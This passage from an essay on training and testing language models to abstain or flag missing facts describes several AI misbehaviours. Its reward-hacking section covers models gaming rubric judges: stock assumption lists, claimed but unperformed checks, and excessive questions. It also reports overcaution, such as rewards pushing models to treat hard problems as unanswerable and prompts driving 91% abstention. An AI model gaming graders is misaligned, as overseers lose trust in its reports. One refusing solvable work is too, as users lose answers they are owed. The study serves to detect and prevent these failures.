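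Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models follow a stated threshold. The main test used 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. With the threshold at 75%, the models declined 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% barely changed the rate, which fell by 0.8 percentage points. The line also raised the rate from 4% to 54% when the prompt stated no scoring rule. The options in the prompt had a large effect, as they did when Yang and Wang offered "flawed" as a status. The larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested did decline more often as the threshold rose, so the smaller models may have failed partly because they are less capable.

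A program can apply the threshold instead. Moon had each model judge separately whether its answer was right, converted that judgement into a probability using questions with known answers, and withheld answers whose probability was below the threshold. The share of questions answered fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%. When the conversion was based on one set of questions and tested on another, the program could score worse than it would have by declining every question. An engineering firm would therefore need solved problems that resemble its own work to set the conversion.

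Users may also dislike a model that declines to answer more often. A ScienceAlert article discusses what would happen if ChatGPT answered "I don't know" to 30% of queries. That figure is realistic for a hard test. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), training a small model to be more cautious led it to refuse about 30% of the questions in FactScore, a test of long factual answers. In engineering problems, a model can often state an assumption and continue instead of refusing.

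### From a score to a training reward

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) distinguishes between using a benchmark to select a model and using it to train one. Selection merely favours models that already guess. If the benchmark also supplies the training reward, that training never reinforces declining to answer.

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program or a judge model scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score can also reward flagging that a problem is incomplete. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for correctly answering an answerable problem or refusing an unanswerable one, and 0 for anything else.

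This rule has a side effect. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p the probability that the model solves it if it is answerable. Refusing earns u on average and answering earns (1 − u)p, so refusing pays when

u > p/(1 + p).

Refusing has the higher expected reward only when u is above 47% for a problem the model would solve 90% of the time, but that threshold falls to 17% for a problem it would solve 20% of the time. The reward therefore encourages a model to treat difficult problems as unanswerable, much as gpt-oss-120b rejected valid mechanics problems because they were hard to calculate by hand. Separate replies for "this problem is flawed" and "I can't solve this" could be scored differently, but somebody would have to decide how much reward an honest admission of difficulty should receive.

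Rubrics extend this kind of training to answers that no program can mark. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 prompts in medicine and a similar number in science. A language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. During training, Qwen2.5-7B wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. In one version, the reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

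Training with rubrics improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, compared with training on the judge's marks without a rubric. The GPQA-Diamond gain is more convincing evidence of better answers, because HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics. Criteria written for each prompt worked better than a fixed list of general criteria.

Such training would reward beam answers that mention the sideways restraint over those that don't. If none of the 16 answers mentioned it, they would all get the same score on that criterion, and the model would learn nothing from it. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes training that combines computed rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones, and reports that the combination did better than either alone. In engineering, a program could score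 the section size and a rubric could score whether the answer mentions the restraint.

### Meeting the criteria without improving the answer

Reward hacking means raising the score without improving what the score is meant to measure. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for it while training a similar model on medical and science questions. As the judge, they used either GPT-4o-mini, as Gunjal and colleagues did, or the stronger gpt-oss-120b. At regular intervals, they had three leading models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met, and measured the share that all three rejected.

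| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120b | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

In about a third of the rejected cases, the training judge treated something absent or unstated as if it were there. If a judge treats unstated assumptions as stated, training rewards the model for leaving them out.

Using a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, didn't solve the whole problem. After medical training with this judge, the three leading models chose the trained model's answers over the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they chose the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

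One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. The evidence for this is a correlation. Only models judged these comparisons, and the researchers ran each training set-up only once. But the judges preferred the shorter originals, even though model judges often favour longer answers.

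### Gaming the three engineering criteria

These experiments did not cover engineering, so we can only predict how a model would game the three criteria. The easiest way would be to use a stock list of assumptions. A model could end every beam answer with the same twelve, including "the floor holds the top of the beam", and earn marks whenever one matched the rubric.

The obvious countermeasure is to deduct marks for irrelevant assumptions. If a consequential assumption earns 2 marks and an irrelevant one loses half a mark, listing an assumption raises the expected score when its chance of being consequential is above 0.5/2.5, or 20%. A deduction of 2 marks raises this threshold to 50%. This shortens the list, but the model also learns to leave out an assumption with a 40% chance of changing the design. A rubric may also wrongly penalise a relevant assumption that its writer overlooked. Another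 countermeasure is to vary the problems so that the stock list is sometimes false, such as by putting the beam in an open shed with no floor, but each variation needs its own worked solution.

A model could also claim checks that it never made. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fooled rubric judges by writing long evaluations of their own answers. An answer should earn the mark for checking only if it shows the numbers, so that a program can recompute them. This requirement makes answers longer, and the program has to handle calculations laid out in many ways. A model could also still choose checks that would never reveal a mistake. Planted errors can test whether its checks catch mistakes, but they take expert time to design. If the claimed check is a simulation, the grader can compare the claim with a log of the programs the model ran, provided the log is available.

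A model could exploit the third criterion by asking about everything, since it would eventually ask about the missing fact. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) discourages this with a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that are relevant to a gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Suppose a pump problem lacks two facts. A model that asks ten questions and finds both has a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an Ask-F1 of 0.33. A model that asks one good question has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an Ask-F1 of 0.67, even though it still can't solve the problem.

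Ask-F1 is undefined for a complete problem because there are no gaps to find. Complete problems therefore need their own penalty for asking, as in the beam rubric, and must be mixed in with the incomplete ones, unlabelled. Including them makes the test larger and requires a decision about the proportion of each type. If half the training problems are incomplete, a model may learn to treat problems as incomplete far more often than its users' questions are.

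Some measures apply to all three criteria. A stronger training judge reduces false credit but costs more to run. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tracks the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and a stronger judge rejects. The method randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step so that the model never trains twice on the same rubric, but this makes the reward at each step less complete. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in a rubric before training starts, which only helps with faults that a person or program has found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built known biases into a judge so that they could identify when a model began to exploit them.

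### Behaviour on request

Models often show these behaviours only when a prompt requests them. For example, o4-mini seldom reported flawed mathematical premises until the prompt told it to check. Whether the rate measured with such an instruction should count depends on who will use the model. An engineering firm can add the instruction to every request, but a student who doesn't know that a pump has an efficiency is unlikely to ask whether the question left it out.

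The prompted rate mainly shows what a model can do, and the unprompted rate shows what a user will get by default. Reporting only one can hide an important difference, as the example of two hypothetical models shows.

| | Missing facts flagged | False alarms on complete problems |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, no instruction | 20% | 1% |
| Model A, told to report gaps | 90% | 15% |
| Model B, no instruction | 60% | 3% |
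| Model B, told to report gaps | 65% | 4% |

Model A looks better than Model B when prompted and worse when not. If 50 of a firm's 1,000 questions lack a fact, Model A with prompting would find 45 of the 50 but raise about 140 false alarms. Model B with no instruction would find 30 and raise about 30 false alarms. A large rise in detection after prompting may therefore come partly from the model flagging more questions whether or not they lack a fact. In Moon's study, a prompt line offering "I abstain" as an answer led the models to decline 91% of questions, although they got 35% to 61% right when they had to answer.

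Models trained with a stated rule still need an unprompted test. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so good behaviour under a stated rule may not appear in ordinary use. The exact wording of the prompt also matters. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to decline when its chance of being right was below the stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, it answered only 1% of the questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that to at least 93%. Benchmarks should therefore publish the prompt wording with each rate. A model might likewise omit the disclosures it was trained to make when an engineer asks for "just the beam size", so the unprompted tests should include short, hurried requests.
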